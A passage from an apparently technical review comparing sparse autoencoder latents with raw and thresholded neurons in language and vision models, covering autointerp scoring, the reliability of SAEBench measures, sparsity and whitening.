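A unit's strongest activations are usually its most coherent. In Paulo and Belrose's test, human accuracy was 64% overall but 78% on passages from the top tenth of a latent's activations. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual latents. Essentially all of the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. A latent for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

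Paulo and Belrose tested whether a latent's weak and strong activations mean the same thing. They took five passages that activate the same latent, four from one tenth of its activation range and an intruder from another. If the latent represented a single concept that is either present or absent, nobody should find the intruder more often than chance, which is 20%. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among strong examples 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time, which is below chance. This suggests that strong activations share a clear pattern that weak ones lack, and that a description written from the top examples covers only part of what a latent does.

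Whether denoising could explain an advantage for latents depends on which examples the test uses. A threshold removes weak activations and leaves the strong ones in the same order, so thresholding a neuron can't change its score on a test that uses only the top examples. An advantage for latents on such a test must come from something else, such as better directions or competition between units. If a test samples the whole range of activations, a threshold could raise the score without changing the direction. Templeton and colleagues found that even latents can benefit from a threshold, since setting their weakest activations to zero made them more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error.

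Most tests also measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the unit fires) much better than sensitivity (whether the unit fires when the concept is present), so a latent that fires on only a tenth of the relevant passages could still get an excellent specificity score. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring sensitivity because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active latent in each.

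Units that rarely fire are also hard to test on randomly sampled passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. A judge given the description "Socrates" will then correctly predict that the latent never fires in the sample, and the test won't reveal that the description omits Los Angeles. Many tests avoid this problem by deliberately including passages on which the latent fires.

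The average score also depends on how much weight each unit gets. The usual score weights every latent equally, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in a 2025 Google DeepMind progress update that this can be misleading. For example, an SAE might have 9,000 latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens and score 0.9, and 1,000 latents that each fire on a tenth of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.82, but a typical token activates about 100 of the frequent latents and only about one of the rare ones. Weighting each latent by how often it fires gives an average of 0.11, which is a much better description of the latents a researcher would see active on a given sentence.

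Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of average changed their results. Plain averages showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages showed that nearly all types of SAE became less interpretable as more latents were active at once. The exception was a JumpReLU variant with an extra penalty on frequent latents, which became more interpretable again when many latents were active. Within the SAEs they examined in detail, latents that fired more often tended to have lower scores.

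A similar problem nearly hid a result in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts biomolecular structures. The researchers found no difference in interpretability between the most and least stable latents when matched for how often they fired. They later realised that the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range, where almost no latent was clearly interpretable.

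### Are the most active latents the least clear?

Zhang and Wang looked at this problem on a much larger scale. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, sampling over 28,000 latents, and ranked the latents by dominance instead of firing rate. A latent's dominance on one input is its share of the total activation,

zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ

which they average over many inputs. A few latents carry a lot of this total. In the median SAE, the ten that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries contain thousands of latents. In some SAEs they account for over 30%.

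To score a latent, Zhang and Wang gave the judge a description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range. The judge had to rank all three correctly by activation strength, which guessing achieves one time in six. This tests whether a description captures strength more strictly than detection does. In a check on 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang swapped the high and middle activations so that a description could be right about when the feature fires but wrong about how strongly. Their method scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

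The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This difference remained when the researchers matched latents for firing frequency, asked for longer descriptions and swapped the explainer and judge models, but it varied between SAE designs. In BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant, while in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs the most dominant latents did not score significantly lower. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because their training settings left many latents active in those two designs.

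An overall difference of 2.3 percentage points is too small to reverse a large advantage over neurons, but it shows that a plain average slightly overstates how interpretable the latents a researcher will see most often are. Zhang and Wang didn't score any raw basis, with or without thresholding, so we can't tell from their study whether the same is true of neurons.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Two latents counted as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

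Some of these pairs split one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, in an SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on the word "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions had one of only 0.21. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. In prompts where neither latent was active, adding either decoder direction to the model's activations made the same target word, "aim", more likely by a similar amount.

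A person who judged these two latents separately might find both clear. An SAE's latents can fire at uncorrelated times and still duplicate each other's contributions to the reconstruction. Tests that score one latent at a time, including all the autointerp methods above, can't detect this duplication.

### The audit of SAEBench

Many papers rely on SAEBench, a standard test suite that includes a detection-based autointerp score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures by repeating each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores as SAEs trained, and comparing the scores with the truth on synthetic data where the features are known.

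Autointerp scores varied little when the test was repeated. Chanin scored 1,000 random latents from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B five times, with a mean score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The difference between two SAEs scored once each has a standard deviation √2 times as large. Allowing for this and the small number of repeats, Chanin calculates that two scores must differ by about 0.016, or 3.93 times the standard deviation of a single score, before we can be 95% confident that one SAE is better.

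In this SAE, much of the noise came from which latents the test sampled. Scoring the same 1,000 latents each time halved the standard deviation to 0.002. Smaller samples are noisier. In a separate check with 200 latents from a narrower SAE, the standard deviation was about 0.01. A study that compares 100 latents with 100 neurons can therefore detect a large gap, but a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise.

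Chanin rejects two of SAEBench's measures altogether. Both test whether an SAE separates concepts, not whether people can understand its latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, it might learn to recognise doctors from texts in which every doctor is male. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
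- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a separate classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether that classifier suffers more than the others.

SCR and TPP scores can both get worse as an SAE gets better. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell during training in two of four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents. TPP was also very noisy. With 50 latents removed, its mean was 0.094, and two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable.

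Chanin confirmed the problem on synthetic data by training 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and measuring how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. At the standard setting, TPP's rank correlation with this measure was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65, but it scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64.

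The more reliable measures were two versions of sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from just a few latents. The main version correlated with the truth at between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks, but it was poor at separating good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, the classifier recognised single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

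Chanin couldn't check autointerp against the truth in this way because synthetic features have no meaning that can be put into words. Autointerp scores are repeatable, but their validity is much harder to establish. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between designs that clearly exceeded chance variation, and autointerp wasn't one of them.

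In another experiment in the audit, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working SAE, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. The autointerp score stayed at 0.790, and the sparse probing score didn't change much either. But a score from RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity without changing others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

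Autointerp scores depend only on when a latent fires, so they can't by themselves support the strong reading of SAEs, which is largely a claim about decoder directions. They aren't a very demanding test of encoders either, since an equally sparse SAE with random weights still scored 0.694, and Korznikov and colleagues report high scores for SAEs with parts frozen at random values.

### Head-to-head comparisons with neurons

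Three studies directly compared learned units with neurons. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used a one-layer language model, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested people on two image classifiers. None of the studies made the neurons as sparse as the learned units.

| Study | Learned units | Raw units | Equally sparse? | Main test |
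|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | SAE latents trained on hidden neurons | The same layer's hidden neurons | No | One researcher's ratings, whole activation range |
| Templeton and colleagues | SAE latents trained on the residual stream | Hidden neurons from earlier MLP layers | No | Language-model descriptions and predictions |
| Colin and colleagues | Directions from matrix factorisation | Single channels after ReLU | No | Choices by 392 people, strongest activations |

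Bricken and colleagues had the cleanest choice of raw units, since their SAE took neurons as its input. In their human evaluation, as Colin and colleagues describe it, a single author rated 162 latents and neurons, using examples from across each unit's activation range, and found the latents substantially more interpretable. This early result was important because it suggested that thousands of readable units were hidden in the 512 neurons of a small model. But it relied on one person's judgement, and because the examples included weak activations, the neurons may have been rated lower for noise that a threshold would have removed.

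Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a large commercial model. They inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and seemed much less interpretable. To measure the difference, they had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average and were also more specific on the 0-to-3 rubric.

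In this study, the latents came from the residual stream halfway through the model, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers, while each neuron came from a single MLP layer. The latents might therefore be clearer partly because the residual stream contains information that no single layer does. But neurons were a harder baseline to beat than the residual stream's own coordinates.

The researchers also checked whether the SAE's latents just duplicated existing neurons. For a random subset of latents from their smallest SAE, they calculated the correlation between each latent and every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They found no strong correlations with individual coordinates of the residual stream either.

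This is evidence against the version of the modest reading in which latents are cleaned-up neurons, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a neuron carries background noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its value rises by 10 whenever a concept appears, which happens once in 1,000 tokens. A latent that fires at exactly those moments is a perfectly denoised version of the neuron. But the concept adds a variance of only about 10² × 0.001 = 0.1 to the neuron, compared with 1 from the noise. The correlation between the latent and the neuron is therefore

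√(0.1 / 1.1) ≈ 0.30

So a low correlation is compatible with a very close relationship when a latent fires rarely and the neuron is noisy.

The manual check that followed is stronger evidence. In this example, almost all of the neuron's strongest activations would be on the concept, because ordinary noise would hardly ever reach 10 standard deviations. The resemblance would be obvious from its top passages. Templeton and colleagues looked at the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning. Most of these latents probably weren't denoised single neurons, though they could still have been simple combinations of a few neurons.

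### A test with hundreds of people

Colin and colleagues provide the best human evidence, but they learned their units with CRAFT, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, rather than with an SAE. Like an SAE, CRAFT approximates each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, but it requires both the directions and their strengths to be non-negative. The researchers chose it because activations after a ReLU can't be negative and because they consider it more stable than SAE training.

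They chose 80 neurons from each of ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks that classify photographs. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then paired each neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, which responded to some of the same images.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the experiments successfully. Each participant judged either neurons or learned directions, not both.

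In the first experiment, on ResNet50, people were right 83.5% of the time with learned directions and 78.8% of the time with neurons. But the researchers noticed that participants could sometimes succeed without identifying the pattern. For example, if all the contrasting images showed monkeys, participants could reject the new image that had a monkey in it. The second experiment therefore used contrasting images from similar categories where possible. The gap widened, with people right 85.1% of the time with learned directions and 76.2% with neurons, so learned directions reduced errors by more than a third. In VGG16, with the same control, accuracy was 81.5% with learned directions and 77.1% with neurons.

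The researchers also checked whether the learned directions affected the networks' decisions, since a direction can be readable without affecting the output. On average, each direction influenced the decisions at least as much as its partner neuron did, according to a standard gradient-based estimate.

Weak activations can't explain this advantage, because participants saw only images from the top of each unit's range. Setting weak activations to zero would have left almost every trial unchanged. Something other than a threshold must have helped, which makes this study better evidence for the strong reading than the two on language models. But it doesn't show that the directions alone were responsible. In matrix factorisation, the ten directions compete to explain each image, and this competition could also have changed which images ranked highest.

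The differences between the networks and their layers also fit the strong reading. The learned directions were spread over more neurons in ResNet50 than in VGG16, as we would expect if ResNet50 has more superposition. The benefit of using them was also about twice as large in ResNet50. In both networks, learned directions were easier to understand in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. However, two networks are too few to establish a general relationship.

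The design also limits what we can conclude about SAEs from the result. CRAFT learned just ten directions from images that one neuron had already selected, which is much easier than finding thousands of directions for everything a layer does. Colin and colleagues say that directions learned from a layer's full range of activations still need testing. Even the neurons were fairly interpretable, since people identified the right image more than three quarters of the time.

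### How much of the score is sparsity?

Sparsity may be a simpler explanation for the results of the comparisons in language models. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so a short description only has to cover a few situations. An ordinary neuron is active much more often, so its description has to cover many more.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that sparsity can make neurons more interpretable even without an SAE. It compares two transformers of the same width, one trained with a TopK rule that kept only the strongest neurons active and one trained without it. A language model described 100 random neurons from each, then used the descriptions to predict which of 20 new passages activated each neuron (half did). Neurons in the sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 in the dense model and 0.5 for guessing. Width made much less difference, as a narrower dense model that predicted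 text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605.

All of these units were neurons, so a separately trained dictionary can't explain the gap of 0.2. The gap is also more than ten times the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable for SAEBench's version of autointerp, although the two tests differ in their details. But the sparse transformer used the TopK rule from the start of training, so its neurons may have learned different directions. Thresholding an ordinary model's neurons after training is a cleaner test of denoising, because it changes when the neurons fire but not their directions.

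## Does the advantage survive when neurons are thresholded too?

If latents score better than neurons only because they are inactive more often, thresholding the neurons should close the gap. Three research groups have run versions of this test and disagree about how much of the gap closes.

### Separating the direction from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 residual coordinates and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. They compared SAE latents with the existing coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions whose readings are as far as possible from a normal distribution. To score each unit by simulation, they had GPT-4 describe it from five strongly activating pieces of text. GPT-3.5 then used that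 description to predict the unit's activation on every token of ten more pieces, five strongly activating and five random.

The latents in these SAEs have the form ReLU(f·x + b), and the learned bias b was almost always negative. If b is −2, the latent stays at zero until f·x exceeds 2. An early experiment on one MLP layer separated the effect of this threshold from that of the latent's direction. The researchers removed the bias from the latents and gave the neurons and random directions a proportionate negative bias followed by a ReLU.

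Even without their bias, the latents scored clearly higher than the neurons. Adding a threshold to neurons or random directions raised their scores only slightly, if at all. In this layer, the direction seems to have mattered more than the threshold, which supports the strong reading.

However, the test may have hidden some of the benefit of denoising. The random pieces of text had to include some variation in the unit's activation. Once a neuron has a threshold, only text on which it fires fairly strongly qualifies, and such text tends to resemble the neuron's top examples. This makes the two harder for the judge to tell apart, which could cancel out the benefit of less noise. The threshold clearly mattered for the latents, whose descriptions became almost useless on random text without it. The experiment was also small, with a single dictionary of 2,048 latents and at most 150 scored units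 per method.

### A misleading score in the residual stream

In the first results from the residual stream, latents scored no higher on average than the stream's own coordinates. This was puzzling because the architecture gives no reason to expect those coordinates to be readable. But when the researchers scored strongly activating text and random text separately, the latents scored higher on both.

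The cause was that some coordinates stay high throughout a whole piece of text, such as one that consists mostly of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then lets the judge tell strongly activating text from random text, even if it says nothing about which tokens within the text have the highest values. Suppose a coordinate averages 8 in strongly activating text and 0 in random text, and varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A judge that predicts 8 for every token of the first kind and 0 for every token of the second captures the variance between the two kinds (16) but none of the variance within them (4). Its score, the correlation over all the tokens, is

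√(16/20) ≈ 0.89

although its correlation within either kind is zero. A latent that picks out individual tokens can easily get a lower combined score while telling us much more about what the model is processing.

In the published results, the latents scored far higher than every baseline in the early layers, even on the combined score. The stream's coordinates were no more interpretable there than random directions. The latents' lead shrank in later layers: by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. When the researchers scored only random text, every method did worse, but the latents stayed ahead.

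Cunningham and colleagues also thresholded the PCA and ICA directions by keeping only the K largest activations on each token, with K equal to the average number of active latents in a comparable SAE. Thresholding accounted for only a small part of the latents' lead. This is good evidence that sparsity alone doesn't make just any set of directions interpretable, but PCA is also limited because its directions must be orthogonal. They didn't apply this control to the residual stream's coordinates or to neurons.

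In one of their examples, a latent fires almost only on apostrophes. They looked for the residual coordinate that best represents apostrophes and found that apostrophes made up a large share of its most extreme values but explained very little of its middle and lower range. A high threshold would make the coordinate look like an apostrophe detector, but it would miss many apostrophes. The latent reads from many coordinates, and this one is only the tenth largest contributor. None of the top nine had apostrophes among its strongest activations, so the latent can't be a cleaned-up version of any single coordinate.

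The gain in interpretability didn't depend on having more latents than dimensions. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per latent as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Interpretability was weakly correlated (about 0.2) with how skewed and heavy-tailed the activations along a direction were. This makes sense if interference is roughly normally distributed, because rare, very large activations then suggest that the direction tracks one particular feature.

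### Latents far ahead in larger models

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) state in the abstract of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that latents are much more interpretable than neurons, even thresholded ones. They studied two much larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On each token, they kept the 32 or 256 most active neurons and set the others to zero.

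Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and acted as the judge. Each unit's score came from 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, so guessing would be right half the time. The activating examples came in equal numbers from each tenth of the unit's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The table gives median scores.

| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
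| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on MLP outputs, 262,000 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

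Making the neurons sparser, by keeping 32 instead of 256, raised the fuzzing score by only 0.03 for Gemma and 0.01 for Llama. Gemma's top 32 neurons still scored less than half as far above chance as the latents of its larger SAE, and Llama's neurons barely beat chance.

Fuzzing scores can be misleading because a judge can sometimes find the answer without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents. Each activating example was a 17-token window with the latent's peak in the middle. A simple rule that did not use the description had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that were given it.

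This problem probably didn't affect Paulo and colleagues much. They didn't centre their examples on the active tokens, and when they gave the judge random descriptions, its median score dropped to 0.51. A judge that relied on how the examples were built would have scored well with any description.

### Thresholded neurons almost level with latents

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They treated an MLP layer as a dictionary, with each hidden neuron's activation as a latent's value and its output direction as a decoder direction, so they could run SAEBench on the neurons without training anything. In the thresholded version, they kept only the ten neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token.

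They compared the neurons with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, where one existed, a transcoder. The table gives their results for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last row shows results for a network with random weights, which serves as a floor.

| Units | Autointerp, Gemma | Autointerp, Llama | Sparse probing, Gemma | Sparse probing, Llama | Explained variance, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama |
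|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | – | 0.854 | – | 0.637 | – |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.876 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.160 | 0.238 |
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.837 | – | – |

Thresholding closed about 85% of the autointerp gap between neurons and SAE latents in both models (0.062 of 0.072 in Gemma and 0.056 of 0.066 in Llama). Ye and colleagues give intervals of about ±0.27 around these scores and conclude that the methods don't differ substantially. Chanin's repeated runs suggest that the averages are much more stable than those intervals imply, and that a difference of 0.016 is reliable when the test covers 1,000 units. By that standard, the improvement from thresholding is real, but the SAE's remaining lead of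 0.010 could easily be noise.

This is the best support so far for the modest reading, since thresholding left the neurons' directions unchanged.

But part of it may come from how SAEBench calculates the score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests each unit on 14 passages: two of its strongest, two more sampled according to how strongly they activate the unit, and ten random ones. The score is the share that the judge gets right. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a passage counts as active if the unit's activation exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in the passage. A unit that rarely fires will be inactive on nearly all the random passages, so a judge that always answers "inactive" would score about 10/14, or 0.71. An unthresholded neuron is likely to exceed 1% of its maximum on many random passages, where that answer would be wrong.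 Thresholding could therefore raise a neuron's score by making "inactive" the right answer more often, even if its description became no more accurate.

Thresholding also didn't help in every model. Ye and colleagues applied it to seven Pythia models of different sizes. The autointerp score rose from 0.727 to 0.766 in the smallest, Pythia-70M, but changed by less than 0.01 in the other six. One possible reason is that Pythia has ordinary MLPs, while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 have gated ones, but the experiment doesn't test this. Values of k that improved sparse probing could also make autointerp worse.

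### What thresholding throws away

The top ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance in Gemma's MLP output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Someone may understand each of those ten neurons well and still miss most of what the layer added to the residual stream. The comparison isn't quite even, because the SAEs for Gemma have close to 100 active latents per token, about ten times the number of neurons kept. Keeping more neurons would capture more of the output but also restore more weak activations.

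The information lost to thresholding lowers sparse probing scores. In Gemma, the full set of neurons scored 0.827, not far behind the SAE. After thresholding, the score fell to 0.768, below the 0.798 of an untrained network. In Llama, neurons nearly matched the SAE until they were thresholded. Thresholding therefore makes neurons easier to describe but worse at detecting concepts, because their weaker activations contain signal as well as noise.

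Neurons did better than SAE latents on absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one also encodes the general concept. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE with separate "pig" and "mammal" latents needs both to describe a pig. If the "pig" latent's decoder direction also includes the "mammal" direction, the "pig" latent is enough, and the sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "mammal" latent then fires for mammals except pigs. SAEBench measures absorption with words that start with a given letter. The SAEs scored 0.087 in Gemma and 0.097 in Llama (lower is better), while neurons scored 0.000 in both, with or without thresholding.

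It makes sense that neurons avoid this problem, since they weren't trained with a sparsity penalty. But a low absorption score isn't evidence that units are interpretable, because the untrained network also scored low (0.007 in Gemma and 0.002 in Llama), and its neurons have learned no concepts.

The other SAEBench measures are less informative. On RAVEL, changing either latents or neurons usually left other facts intact, but almost never changed the intended one. The SAEs scored much higher on spurious correlation removal, with 0.170 against 0.045 for thresholded neurons in Gemma. However, Ye and colleagues found that measure highly unstable, and Chanin rejects it.

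### A human check on 200 units

One of the researchers also read the top ten passages for 50 random units from each of four methods in Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which method each unit came from. The researcher classed a unit as superficial if it responded to something like a particular word, conceptual if it responded to a broader theme, and uninterpretable otherwise.

| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
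|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The numbers of conceptual units were nearly identical. Transcoders had many more interpretable units overall, but mostly because they had more superficial ones. This annotator could not make sense of 70% of the SAE latents.

This sample is too small to establish that neurons and SAE latents are equally interpretable. With 50 units per method and about 30% of them interpretable, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a 15-point advantage for either one could easily go unnoticed. The annotator also saw only each unit's strongest activations, which is where Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons compare best with learned features.

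In a second task, an annotator guessed which method each unit came from. They recognised 86% of the ordinary neurons, but only 28% of the thresholded neurons, 18% of the transcoder latents and 13% of the SAE latents. The annotator said they had recognised ordinary neurons by their small, highly variable activations, not by what the neurons represented. Once thresholding removed this clue, the annotator could no longer reliably tell neurons from latents.

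### Similar scores, different units

If thresholded neurons and learned latents are about equally readable, they might be the same units. To check, Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of Gemma 2 2B's neurons with the decoder directions of a transcoder for the same layer. For each unit in one set, they found the unit in the other with the highest cosine similarity. Annotators compared the top passages for a sample of these pairs. Pairs with a cosine above 0.9 matched in meaning more than 60% of the time, while pairs below 0.3 almost never did.

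Only 527 pairs were above 0.9, which is 5.7% of the 9,216 neurons and 3.2% of the 16,384 transcoder latents. At the low end, 41% of neurons and 66% of transcoder latents had no counterpart above 0.3. The rest fell in between, so the number of units that count as matching depends heavily on the cutoff.

The researchers then classified samples of matched and unmatched units by hand. Of 50 neurons with a counterpart in the transcoder, 23 were interpretable, compared with 9 of 50 without one. This fits the modest reading that training keeps good existing directions. But 28% of the transcoder latents without a matching neuron were conceptual, nearly the same share as among matched units (32%), and those latents can't be denoised copies of single neurons.

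Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unmatched latents. The transcoder might have split polysemantic neurons into their simpler parts, as the strong reading predicts, or it might have learned readable categories that the MLP doesn't use. Their analysis can't distinguish between the two, because both would produce readable latents that don't resemble any neuron.

### Why do the two large studies disagree?

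Paulo et al. and Ye et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B and used SAEs trained on its MLP outputs, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. On detection, the SAE latents beat the top 32 neurons by 0.26 in Paulo et al., but beat the top 10 neurons by only 0.010 in Ye et al.

The difference in k probably explains very little. Going from 256 neurons to 32 barely changed Llama's scores in the first study, so going from 32 to 10 is unlikely to have closed a gap of 0.26.

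The share of active passages in the test matters more. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of inactive passages for both kinds of unit, but correctly flags 82% of active passages for latents and 30% for neurons. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, latents would score 0.86 and neurons 0.60, which reproduces the gap of 0.26. If 4 of the 14 passages were active, latents would score 0.88 and neurons 0.73, a gap of 0.15. Ye and colleagues describe a test with two active passages, which would reduce the gap to 0.07. SAEBench's scoring therefore shrinks differences, but not enough to explain a gap as small as 0.010.

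Some of the remaining difference could come from how strong the tested activations were. Two of SAEBench's four activating passages are the strongest available, which favors neurons. Paulo and colleagues gave equal weight to every tenth of the activation range, including the weak activations where neurons tend to be least coherent.

The two studies may also have used different kinds of neurons. Ye and colleagues used hidden neurons, but Paulo and colleagues don't specify where theirs come from. If theirs were coordinates of the MLP output or the residual stream, which aren't a privileged basis, scores close to guessing would be unsurprising.

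Finally, the studies used different language models (Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) to write and test the descriptions, and different collections of text. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices like these account for most of the variation in autointerp scores. The choice of text also affects which units researchers can score, since they have to leave out any unit that never fires in the sample.

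Together, these differences could plausibly account for the whole disagreement, but it is still hard to explain why the two studies rank the models in opposite order. In the first study, Llama's thresholded neurons were clearly less interpretable than Gemma's, with fuzzing scores of 0.55 and 0.62. In the second, Llama's scored higher, at 0.807 against 0.772. This might be because the studies used Gemma models of different sizes. Neither study scored the same neurons with both tests, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring and how much from the neurons.

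## What does decorrelation add, and where does it mislead?

Training an SAE can remove the overlap between two units, but thresholding can't, because it leaves each neuron's direction unchanged. Units can be redundant because their values are correlated across inputs, or because their decoder directions overlap, so that they add similar vectors to the reconstruction. It matters which we measure, because an SAE can reduce the correlation by increasing the overlap.

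### Why uncorrelated readings aren't enough

Suppose a set of activation vectors has mean zero and covariance matrix C. Whitening replaces each vector x with

z = C^(−1/2) x

The coordinates of z are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity, I. If we then apply any rotation R, the covariance matrix becomes

R I Rᵀ = RRᵀ = I

Every rotation of whitened data is equally uncorrelated, so we can't identify which axes correspond to features from correlations alone. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, which leaves about 2.65 million angles undetermined for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream.

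For example, suppose two independent features with orthogonal directions each appear at strength 1 on a tenth of inputs. Their strengths, a₁ and a₂, are uncorrelated. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the readings

(a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2

These are uncorrelated too, because their covariance is half the difference between the variances of a₁ and a₂, which is zero. But each reading now responds to both features, so either one would look polysemantic.

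On an average input, 0.2 of the original readings are non-zero, compared with 0.37 of the rotated ones. An SAE's sparsity penalty can therefore favor the original readings over the rotated ones, which decorrelation can't.

PCA uses only variances and correlations. When the variances differ, it picks axes by how much the activations vary along them, which may have little to do with meaning. In the example, the variances are equal, so PCA can't favor any set of axes. ICA typically whitens the data first, then chooses the rotation that makes the values along each axis least normally distributed. This works only if the features themselves aren't normally distributed, because rotating a whitened normal distribution doesn't change it.

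Standard ICA finds at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. An SAE usually has more latents than that, and their linear readouts can't all be uncorrelated, because the covariance matrix of any number of linear readouts of a d-dimensional vector has rank at most d. Thresholds and competition between latents have to remove the remaining correlation, as they did for the two directions with a cosine of 0.6.

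### Whitening before training

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* compares SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without PCA whitening. Whitening improved single-latent sparse probing by about 7%, from 0.757 to 0.812 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK SAEs. This is fairly good evidence, since sparse probing held up better than most measures in Chanin's audit of SAEBench.

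The paper also reports much larger gains for ReLU SAEs on spurious correlation removal (54%) and targeted probe perturbation (372%). But TopK SAEs showed no significant change on either measure, and both measures failed the audit. The researchers didn't measure autointerpretation scores, so the study doesn't show that whitening makes latents easier to describe.

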